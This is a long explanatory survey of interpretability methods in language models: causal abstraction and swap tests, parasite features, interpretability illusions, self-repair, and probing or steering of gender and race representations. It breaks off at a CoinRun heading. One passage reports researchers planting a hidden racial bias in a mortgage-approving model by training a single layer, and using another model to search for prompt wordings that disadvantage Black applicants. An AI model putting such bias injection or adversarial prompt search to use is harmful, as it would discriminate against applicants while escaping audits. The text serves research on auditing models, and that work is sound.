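A model can also use information in a form that a linear probe cannot read, like the unit that is 2 or −1 for nouns and 0 for verbs. Canby and colleagues found some evidence of this in BERT. Interventions based on nonlinear probes were more reliable than those based on linear probes in the early and middle layers, but less reliable in the later layers.

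Information can also be spread over many positions. Suppose each of 16 tokens holds the count plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2. A probe on one token will typically be wrong by about 2, but a later layer that averages all 16 will be wrong by only about 0.5, because averaging divides the noise by √16. This is unlikely to be the main reason in the counting network, because copying a single token there could change the answer.

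An intervention can also miss information that is spread across several positions. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* describes tests on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model that can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. At certain positions, a probe could identify the task with 100% accuracy. Replacing the activations at any one of these positions with those from a different task did not make the model switch tasks in any of its 28 layers. Replacing them at the outputs of all the worked examples at once, in layer 8, made it switch up to 96% of the time.

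## A false feature linking gender to verb number: when an intervention misleads

Replacing the activations at one position missed information that Llama-3.2-3B was using. Conversely, an intervention can make a model appear to use a feature that plays no part in its normal computation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an intervention under which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to determine whether a language model chose "is" or "are". English has no such rule, and the model does not follow one without the intervention. The intervention still did well on the usual test of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

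### Matching a network to an algorithm

The test comes from a framework called *causal abstraction*. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm with an intermediate variable. For verb agreement, the algorithm might work out whether the subject is singular or plural, then choose the verb. The researcher looks for the part of the network's activations that corresponds to this variable and checks the match by activation patching, which means copying that part from the run on a *source* sentence, such as "The keys next to the counter", into the run on a *base* sentence, "The key next to the counter". Changing the variable from singular to plural in the algorithm changes the verb from "is" to "are", so if the match is right, the patch should change the network's output in the same way.

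*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. By the definition in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that every possible swap has the same effect in both the network and the algorithm.

Single units may be the wrong part to copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. It computes

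*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and answers yes if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8, which is right for all four possible inputs. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the value of the first input should change the answer to yes. But copying *h*₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays no. The network does keep the two inputs apart, but along directions rotated by 20 degrees from its units. Copying along the direction (0.94, 0.34) gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer becomes yes.

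*Distributed alignment search* finds such directions automatically. If *b* and *s* are the activations for the base and the source, and *v* is a direction of length 1, the swap replaces *b* with

*b* + (*v*·*s* − *v*·*b*)*v*

The method makes many swaps, compares the network's answers with the algorithm's, and adjusts *v* so that the answers match more closely. The network's weights stay fixed. If a variable takes several directions to represent, the method learns a rotation of the whole list of activations and swaps several of the rotated coordinates.

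Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and answers yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Their algorithm has one variable per pair, which records whether the two objects are equal. In the first layer, distributed alignment search reached a swap accuracy of 100%. The best match from a search through groups of units reached 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

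A second experiment showed that a perfect score can still leave it unclear what a variable means. It used a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search found a perfect match for the variable "the first word implies the second", but Geiger and colleagues could split the matching representation almost perfectly into two records of which words were present. The variable for equal objects did not split this way.

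### How a map can create a feature

Sutter and colleagues begin with a thought experiment about a language model that handles agreement correctly and has a direction that sets the verb's number. They add a unit that records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the model produces exactly the same text as before.

To see what a swap can do, write *g* for the gender unit and *n* for the position along the number direction, and suppose the model writes "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives *g* = −1 and *n* = −1. "The woman next to the counter" gives *g* = 1 and *n* = −1. A linear map can read the difference in *g* between the two sentences and write it to *n*:

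*n* ← *n*(base) + λ(*g*(source) − *g*(base))

With λ = 1, copying from the woman's sentence into the man's changes *n* from −1 to 1, and the model continues with "are". Copying the other way changes *n* from −1 to −3, and the verb stays singular. Both results fit an algorithm in which feminine subjects take plural verbs, but the gender information came from a unit that the rest of the model doesn't use, and the map supplied the link to the verb. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*.

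A rotation is less flexible than a general linear map because it has to read and write along the same direction. A swap along the direction halfway between *g* and *n* changes *n* by only half the difference in *g*, which leaves the man's sentence on the border, at *n* = 0. If the gender unit took the values −3 and 3 instead, the same swap would move *n* to 2.

They prove that a linear map can always create such a link under three conditions:

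- One direction separates the two kinds of input, with a gap between them.
- Pushing the activations far enough along another direction, either way, determines the output.
- Inputs of the same kind lie close enough together, compared with the gap between the kinds.

The reason for the last condition is easiest to see when the two directions are perpendicular. Let *G* be the gap between the kinds and *S* the largest difference within a kind. Let *M* be the largest push that any input might need to reach the other output, and *m* the smallest push that could change an output by accident. A swap between different kinds must change the output, so λ*G* has to exceed *M*. A swap within a kind must not, so λ*S* has to stay below *m*. A suitable λ exists exactly when

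*M*/*G* < *m*/*S*

All of this can happen even if the network itself does not connect the two directions. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, but under stricter conditions, because a rotation cannot amplify a small gap.

The argument about swaps within a kind also assumes that the network gives the same answers as the algorithm on unaltered inputs. In the gender example it does not, since the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". Comparing the model with the algorithm on ordinary sentences would reveal this mismatch, but the comparison does not help when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers.

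### Agreement and addition in real models

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in ordinary language models, without adding any units. To study subject-verb agreement, they used Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained a map that rotates the activations and then stretches them within a plane, using 400 pairs of sentences, and tested it on 50 other pairs. Swapping one coordinate of that plane gave the subject's gender strong control over the verb's number, more than a rotation alone did.

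Results varied in other models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the swap typically multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were about 12 for the swap and 13 for a rotation, so restricting the search to rotations may not prevent parasites.

Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, but the second experiment tested an algorithm that researchers had proposed for adding two-digit numbers. It adds the ones digits, records in a "carry" variable whether the sum exceeds 9, and adds 1 to the sum of the tens digits if it does. If the model uses this algorithm, copying the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets about 99% of such sums right. Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry variable in this model with rotations,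 but the more flexible map succeeded, and worked best in layer 20.

To check whether the model uses this feature, Sutter and colleagues removed the whole plane from the activations. Accuracy on ordinary sums was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. If the ones digits are random, 45% of sums need a carry, so a model that had lost the carry should have made far more mistakes. The plane was therefore sufficient to control the answer but not necessary for addition. It may still contribute slightly, since accuracy was a little lower than after removing random planes.

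They also moved test inputs to points all over the plane and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 only when inputs moved along the other. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map in Pythia on the real rule that plural subjects take plural verbs. There, singular and plural sentences each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. The inputs' positions are stronger evidence than the right angle between the diagonals, because stretching a plane changes its angles.

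Finally, they retrained the map to shift the answer by amounts other than 10. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every whole number from 1 to 9, even though a carry never adds, for example, 7 to a sum. Sutter and colleagues take this as a further sign that the link to 10 is a parasite. More exactly, the result shows that success with 10 is poor evidence of a real link, because the search would probably have succeeded with or without one. Llama may still have a carry variable, perhaps stored nonlinearly.

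Testing on new examples may not expose a parasite. In another experiment, Llama read reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether they were positive. The researchers trained a map to make the topic (food or entertainment) control the answer. On test sentences with entirely new nouns and adjectives, swapping topics typically multiplied the odds of the intended answer by 37.

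### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a narrower version of the problem, which they called an *interpretability illusion*. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output *y* through three units:

(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

*y* = 0·*h*₁ + 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

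The output doesn't depend on *h*₁, and *h*₂ is always 0, so the signal travels through *h*₃. But a swap along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ also controls the output. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the swap changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap uses information from a *disconnected* unit to activate a *dormant* one. Parasite features are more general, because both of their directions may normally be active for unrelated purposes.

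Makelov and colleagues found a realistic case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off at "John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention mechanisms in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later ones use this signal to copy the other name. Each layer also has an MLP, a block that processes each position separately, and the one in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. The researchers searched for the signal there anyway, as well as in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

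| What they copied | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

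The middle column measures preference in log-odds, so a fall of 100% would leave the model with no preference. In the MLP, one direction did more than the whole block, and most of its effect disappeared along with a part that nothing later in the network reads. In the residual stream, the same comparisons made much less difference. ("Disconnected" there means that three mechanisms for copying names ignore it.)

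Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They saw nothing suspicious in an intervention that depends on directions the next layer ignores, because a network's information often lies partly along such directions. They also argued that Makelov and colleagues' check would reject the genuine unit *h*₃. Part of the direction for *h*₃ has no effect on the output, and swapping along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

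This figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to length 1 to strengthen their point, but the output then becomes 5 again. Rescaling the remaining part of the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because both remaining parts point along (0, 2, 1). The check therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between them artificial here, since rotating the three units can exchange their roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, which makes the distinction less arbitrary.

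The two groups also disagreed about what counts as an effect. Wu and colleagues saw the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three with an effect this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues pointed out that preference can fall by 50% when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average preference is about 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% would reduce it to between 6 and 7 to 1, so the MLP direction had a real but weak effect. The parasites in Llama cannot be dismissed as weak, because the swaps there nearly always worked.

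A second case involved facts in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", and the effect again depended on a disconnected part of each direction. Wu and colleagues objected that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it might simply force one answer. A fair test would train on many facts and evaluate on different ones.

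### Maps that can match anything

Nonlinear maps make false matches even easier. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

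If no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations identify the input. A flexible enough map can therefore, in effect, carry out the algorithm itself by identifying the base and the source, computing what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and outputting activations that produce this answer.

In practice, nonlinear maps matched networks to the algorithm even when the networks could not solve the task. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, these maps reached 100% swap accuracy in language models with random weights. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but one of the nonlinear maps matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. The maps were tested on held-out sentences, so memorised examples cannot fully explain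 these scores.

Linear searches can exploit random structure too, though less easily. Geiger and colleagues tried distributed alignment search on random networks with 16 input numbers. It did no better than chance in small networks, but swap accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Researchers therefore have to choose between a restricted map, which may miss features stored in a complicated way, and a flexible one, which may find features that are not there.

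### Activations that no input produces

A swap combines part of one input's activations with the rest of another's, and the result may be a state that no input produces. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also measured such *divergent representations* in real models for three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and a version of distributed alignment search.

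Divergence is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a *hidden pathway*. One example network has a unit that computes

max(0, *a*₁ + *a*₂ − *a*₃ − *a*₄)

Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is 0 for all of them. Suppose a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B input. The activations become (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit rises to 0.5, and the network changes its answer from B to A. The change went entirely through a unit that is never active for a real A, so it doesn't show how the network recognises A, even though it appears to.

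The damage may also appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the same edit gives the intended answer until another part of the input passes a certain value, then produces a third class. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far they move activations from natural ones.

They also tried to reduce the divergence by training the map with an added term that pulls the swapped activations towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small amount of this pull reduced divergence without lowering swap accuracy. In artificial tasks, it made the learned directions work better on new classes.

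This is only a partial safeguard against parasite features, which can move activations into a state that the model reaches naturally, but from other inputs. For example, the number direction takes plural values whenever the subject is plural.

### When removing a feature changes too little

Ablating the carry plane could mislead in the opposite direction, because backup components may have made up for the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. In 2023 work by McGrath and others, which Makelov and colleagues cite, the backups were components later in the model that are normally inactive.

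Suppose one component adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a second adds 7 only if the first is missing. Ablating the first lowers the score by just 3. If the right answer was ahead by 5, the output stays the same, and the first component looks unnecessary even though the model normally relies on it. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the result for the carry plane as strong evidence but not proof that the model doesn't use the plane.

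Testing parts one at a time can also miss a feature they carry jointly. Wu and colleagues searched for the name-order signal in each attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Swap accuracy was 0% for each head alone, but about 48% for their combined output.

### Checking an intervention

Each of these errors suggests a check, but no single check catches them all.

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
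|---|---|---|
| Swap the feature's value between inputs | The output does not follow the algorithm | Links that the map has created |
| Ablate the feature, then the same number of random directions | The feature matters no more than the random directions | Features with backups or copies elsewhere |
| Repeat the search for a nonsensical effect, or in a network with random weights | The search still succeeds | Success there does not rule out a real feature |
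| Test on new inputs, including new kinds of input | The effect disappears | Parasites that also work on new inputs |
| Remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore | Most of the effect disappears | Parasites that use two active directions |
| Plot where natural inputs lie and where the output changes | The inputs differ along one direction and the output changes along another | Structure outside the plotted plane |
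| Compare the altered activations with natural ones | They fall outside the natural range | Natural states reached from the wrong inputs |

The random directions in the second row serve the same purpose as in amnesic probing, where they showed how much damage any removal of that size would do. The controls in the third row need to use the same type of map and amount of training data as the main experiment, because more flexible maps produce more false matches.

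A feature can pass these checks and still be mislabelled. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a search for "arithmetic truth" in three language models that judged whether calculations were correct. The search found a part of the activations that could be used to steer wrong judgements towards right ones. On held-out examples, a probe of this part predicted the model's answer perfectly but predicted the truth no better than chance. The model's answer and the truth are the same whenever the model is right, so they can be distinguished only on examples it gets wrong.

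If the swap works but the ablation has no effect, the result is also ambiguous, because either a parasite or a real feature with a backup can produce this pattern. One way to separate them is to record the outputs of the suspected backup components on the intact run and hold them at those values during the ablation. If the model now gets the answer wrong, it was using the feature and the backup had hidden this. If the answer is still right, a parasite becomes more likely, although another backup may be compensating.

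## Gender, race and occupation in language models

Sutter and colleagues had to train an intervention before gender could control a language model's choice of verb. A classifier can learn to rely on gender without an intervention if gender predicts the label in its training data. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender matched profession perfectly, as the hands matched the phones.

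The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier chose the right profession 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender (counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female) 87.4% of the time, so it had mainly learned gender. These figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the time on female professors and male nurses.

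### Removing features by hand

To find out what the classifier relied on, Marks and colleagues split Pythia's activations into features with sparse autoencoders. They then estimated how much the classifier's error *m* would change if they set a feature's activation *f* to zero:

*m*(0) − *m*(*f*)

Zeroing every feature in turn would take too long, so the researchers estimated the change in *m* from its slope. The slope at a single point can give the wrong estimate. For example, if *m* = max(0, 1 − *f*) and *f* is 2, the slope is 0, which suggests that the feature doesn't matter, but zeroing it raises *m* from 0 to 1. Averaging the slope over points between 2 and 0 gives −½, and multiplying by the change in *f*, which is −2, gives the correct change, 1. They averaged over ten points.

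This procedure picked out 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the passages that activated it most in The Pile, a large collection of general text, and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 of the features unrelated to profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the same biased biographies.

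| Classifier | Right profession | Answer matches gender | Right profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed by measured effect on gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 single units removed by measured effect on gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
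| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would score 50% in the middle column. Choosing features by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing them by their measured effect, and it worked better for the worst group. Measuring the effects required balanced biographies with gender labels. The researchers could not use human judgement to choose single units, because they could interpret almost none of them.

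The biased biographies alone could not have shown which features to remove. The researchers also needed general text, where gender and profession are not perfectly linked, and people who knew which of the two they wanted to keep. They had built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for, but a cue that nobody expected might be harder to recognise. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, so nobody could inspect that part for traces of gender.

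### Features that track a group and features that affect the answer

Marks and colleagues chose features by their effect on the output. Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared this with choosing features by correlation. They wanted to reduce stereotypes about professions in Gemma-2-9B without damaging its ability to recognise the groups associated with names.

They gave the model lists of eight names or professions and asked it to put a race, gender or level of education next to each. The lists drew on 400 names and 41 professions. For names, they measured accuracy. For professions, they measured how far the model's answers were from a reference:

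KL = Σ *P*(*c*) log(*P*(*c*)/*R*(*c*))

*P*(*c*) is the share of the model's answers in category *c*, and *R*(*c*) is the share in the reference. The reference shares are equal across races and across genders, and those for education come from US labour statistics. A KL of 0 means that the model's shares match the reference exactly.

The correlation method ranks features by how closely their activation tracks a demographic label, so it finds features that encode the group. The attribution method ranks them by their estimated effect on the probability of the model's answer, so it finds features that the model uses. Shan and Mueller set the top 100 features in each layer by each method to zero.

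| Bias | Features chosen by | Change in bias | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Attribution | −6.1% | Accuracy on names rose 0.8% |
| Race | Attribution | −34.2% | Accuracy on names fell 2.1% |
| Race | Correlation | Little change | Accuracy on names fell 14.5% |
| Education | Attribution | +75.5% | Gender bias fell 9.7%, race bias 9.4% |
| Education | Correlation | −30.7% | Gender bias fell 4%, race bias rose 3% |

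Attribution worked better for gender and race, but it made the education answers much worse. Without the features that attribution selected, the model gave its most common answer, "bachelor's degree", for every teacher, and its answers for counsellors shifted from mostly master's degrees to mostly bachelor's. Shan and Mueller call this *prior collapse*. If half the people in a job have a bachelor's degree and half a master's, answers split 60 to 40 give a KL of 0.02, while always answering "bachelor's" gives 0.69. The removed features had apparently helped the model tell one job's requirements from another's, and attribution does not distinguish such good uses of a feature from bad ones.

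The choice of reference also matters, because a model so damaged that it guessed at random would spread its answers evenly and appear free of racial and gender bias. Accuracy on names partly guards against this by showing that the model can still recognise groups, but it does not show that the model can still reason about professions.

Removing features can also increase racial bias. The attribution method reduced it for engineers and sheriffs but increased it for janitors and carpenters, and removing only the features that both methods had selected could increase it by over 95%. This may be because some features cancel each other out. If, for a given job, one feature adds 2 to the score for "White" and another adds 2 to the score for "Black", removing just one of them creates a preference.

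The gender result is less impressive than it looks in the table, because most professions did not change. The improvement came from a few, such as cook, CEO and supervisor.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, also began with features that encode a group. They trained race probes on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then searched the last four layers for units whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Setting these units to strongly negative values reduced biased behaviour, but much of it remained. The units may therefore carry only part of the information the models use.

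### Representing groups without using them

In *Encoding Without Influence*, Sharma and Le (2026) separate how language models represent demographic groups from whether those representations affect what the models do. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) adds a third property, whether the model's arrangement of groups matches how they differ in reality.

Robbani used survey answers from 169 groups of Americans, such as Asian Hindus and Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups, he measured the distance between their survey answers and the distance between the language model Mistral-7B's activations when the prompt described each group. He then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. In one of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.67 for all six types of group, so groups with similar opinions tended to have similar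 activations there.

This knowledge barely improved the model's answers. When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, the model's predictions moved towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004 on average, compared with a typical error of about 0.37. In a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, the movement was 3.9% of the error.

The measure counts a change in the prediction only to the extent that it reduces the error. Suppose half of a group agree with a statement, and the model's prediction changes from 30% to 70% when the prompt names that group. The error is 20 points both before and after, so the measured movement is zero even though the prediction moved by 40 points. The average therefore shows that stating a person's identity did not make the predictions much more accurate, but it does not by itself show that identity had little effect on them.

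Robbani also patched the output of all 32 attention heads in layer 11 from one group's run into another's. The effect was clearest for groups defined by race and political ideology (*p* = 0.002), although their arrangement matched the survey poorly, with a correlation of 0.30 after correcting for the choice of the best head. For groups defined by age and party, the corrected correlation was 0.63, but the effect of patching (*p* = 0.022) was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

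This is evidence that a good match does not guarantee use, but six types of group, with 12 pairs tested in each, are too few to show that match and use are unrelated. Robbani also patched only one layer at a time, so copies of the information in other layers may have hidden some effects.

A probe on the single attention head came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. Averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question came closer still. For groups defined by age and party, averaging gave a mean distance from the survey of 0.133, compared with 0.211 for the best probe. The probe's advantage over the model's answers therefore came mostly from predicting how people in general would answer each question, rather than from information about specific groups that is missing from the model's answers.

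### When a model's picture of its user changes its advice

A model might represent a user as more or less competent depending on their gender or race and still give everyone the same advice. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) tested whether this happens in two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B. They found a direction for expertise by subtracting the average activations on sentences like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from those on sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years."

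They then asked 2,000 questions about 20 professions, adding details about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." For each version, they measured how far the activations lay along the expertise direction and how hard the answer was to read. Steering towards expertise made answers harder to read, so the direction can affect the output.

Changing the user's race or gender shifted the expertise score in some models but hardly changed the reading level. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. These differences may not be robust, because Fuentes and Mueller also report no significant differences by gender or race in their summary chart. Income affected both the score and the difficulty of the answers. Stating a relevant profession generally reduced the differences in reading level.

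In a second experiment, the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job based on 111 résumés with names that signalled race and gender. Steering along the expertise direction changed the share of candidates they hired.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards expertise | 74.6% | 78.4% | 98.9% |
| No steering | 49.6% | 78.4% | 95.3% |
| Away from expertise | 24.8% | 52.7% | 41.2% |

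Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss biases inside a model. However, steering may not show how Llama normally decides. Steering it towards expertise made it hire more people, but the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. Google's Gemma-3-12B approved both groups at equal rates and with equal confidence. But its activations differed between the two versions, and the difference grew through most of the network. Adding the average difference back into the activations at certain layers reversed nearly all the decisions.

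The researchers added 5 to 40 times the average difference, whereas changing the name in an application adds it only once. The steering experiment shows that a large enough push along this direction can change a decision. Comparing the applications themselves gives better evidence about ordinary use, and suggests that the names did not matter on average. Steering also worked much better one way than the other, and the way that worked in Gemma-3 was the opposite of the one that worked in the Chinese model Qwen2.5.

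Tripathy and Buckmann are concerned that someone could make the model use the difference. They introduced a consistent bias by training fewer than 6,000 numbers in a single layer. They also had another language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt, and it found wordings that disadvantaged applicants with Black names. An audit of the original model with the original prompt would reveal neither problem.

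A model's inferences about its users may affect some kinds of advice more than others. In informal tests of three commercial models from 2026, one simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about what salary to request. Afterwards, Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at around $85,000, but it had recommended nearly the same salary to both, about $147,500 and $145,000. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern.

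Gemini may have formed its estimate only when asked, so the test does not show that it represented the estimate while giving advice. In three small open models, steering towards higher socioeconomic status raised recommended salaries by 141%.

Requests for books produced larger differences in the commercial models. They recommended more romance novels after a cheerful request with an emoji, and more science fiction and thrillers after a blunt one. The models described the writer of the cheerful request as probably a woman, but an emoji might also suggest a taste for light reading, whatever the writer's gender. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) also reports that commercial models refuse to answer questions such as which careers suit a woman, but use characteristics they infer from context when they recommend careers and activities.

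### Names, dialects and stated identity

Whether a model treats Black and White users differently may depend on how the test signals race. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues compared four cues: a first name, African American Vernacular English, an earlier conversation written by someone from the group, and an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male". They added these cues to 14,440 questions about healthcare, salaries and law, and gave the questions to three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

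For each question, researchers measured how a cue changed the answer compared with no cue, then correlated these changes across questions. Names from different lists had almost identical effects (correlation 0.99). Names and explicit statements had similar effects (0.84), but the effects of dialect correlated with those of the other cues at only 0.49 on average. Conclusions about bias could even reverse depending on the cue. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues made favourable answers more common for Black users and others made them less common.

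One reason is that models do not recognise the cues equally well. Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B to guess each user's race.

| Cue for a Black user | Share identified as Black |
|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% |
| Dialect | 14.8% |
| First name, depending on the list | 4.8% to 11.5% |
| Earlier conversation, depending on the dataset | 0.13% to 1.7% |

Llama nearly always guessed "White" unless the prompt stated the user's race, so it may have encoded more about race than its guesses showed. Even so, the table is a reason to be careful with audits that rely on names. If changing a name has no effect, the model may not use race, or it may not have associated the name with a race.

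The cues also change the prompt's reading level. Earlier conversations raised it by about five school grades, and translation into dialect lowered it by about two thirds of a grade. Reading level had its own effect on the answers, so a difference between the answers to the original and translated prompts could come from race, sentence length or both.

Tonneau and colleagues also found that, for the same kind of cue, the changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98, which they interpret as weak differentiation between the groups. But the correlation partly reflects the effect of adding any cue at all. Suppose a cue changes the answer by *a* + *b* for Black users and by *a* − *b* for White users, where *a* and *b* vary independently across questions with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The correlation is then (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, even though race affects the answer to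 nearly every question. The direct comparisons of outcomes for Black and White users are more informative.

Language models can still recover a concept after an obvious cue is removed. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that models identified the intended ethnic or cultural group at an overall rate of 0.757 from résumés without names, with the candidates' listed languages held constant. Every model succeeded every time when the remaining clues were most obvious, but the rate ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 across models when the clues were faintest.

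### When the label is wrong

People can also mislabel a feature if they judge it only by the texts that activate it most. Suppose a feature responds to the letters "coff", and so activates on both "coffee" and "coffin". If "coffee" appears 50 times as often as "coffin" and activates the feature equally strongly, a sample of 20 strong examples will contain no "coffin" about two thirds of the time. Someone reading such a sample would reasonably label the feature "coffee". Removing the feature to test whether the model uses the concept of coffee would then also change how the model processes text about funerals.

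A label for a group can be inaccurate in the same way. Hu and colleagues trained some of their race probes on clinical notes that mention race only indirectly, through a patient's language or country of origin. In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting probe direction for "White" promoted the words "Russia", "Kremlin", "Putin" and "Moscow", and it promoted Russia-related words in the other two models too. The direction for "Black" promoted "Haiti" and "Caribbean". These directions represent countries and regions at least as much as race, so steering with them would not be a clean test of whether a model uses race.

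Labels can also be too general or too specific. Researchers who repeated some of Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders, using open autoencoders for Llama 3.1, had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. They also found that the effects of steering with a feature depended on the layer, the strength and the context.

Showing that a label is wrong requires examples for which it and the alternative labels lead to different predictions, such as texts about coffins, or about White patients with no connection to Russia. In the biographies, these examples were female professors and male nurses. If the researchers had mistaken features about nursing for features about women, removing those features would have made the classifier worse at recognising male nurses.

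## CoinRun: the coin or the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that has learned to collect coins therefore plays the same way as one that has learned to run right, just as a classifier for nurses and a classifier for women would have given the same labels to the biased biographies.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles, some of which move. The level ends when the character touches an obstacle, reaches the coin, or has taken 1,000 steps. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

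### Actor and critic

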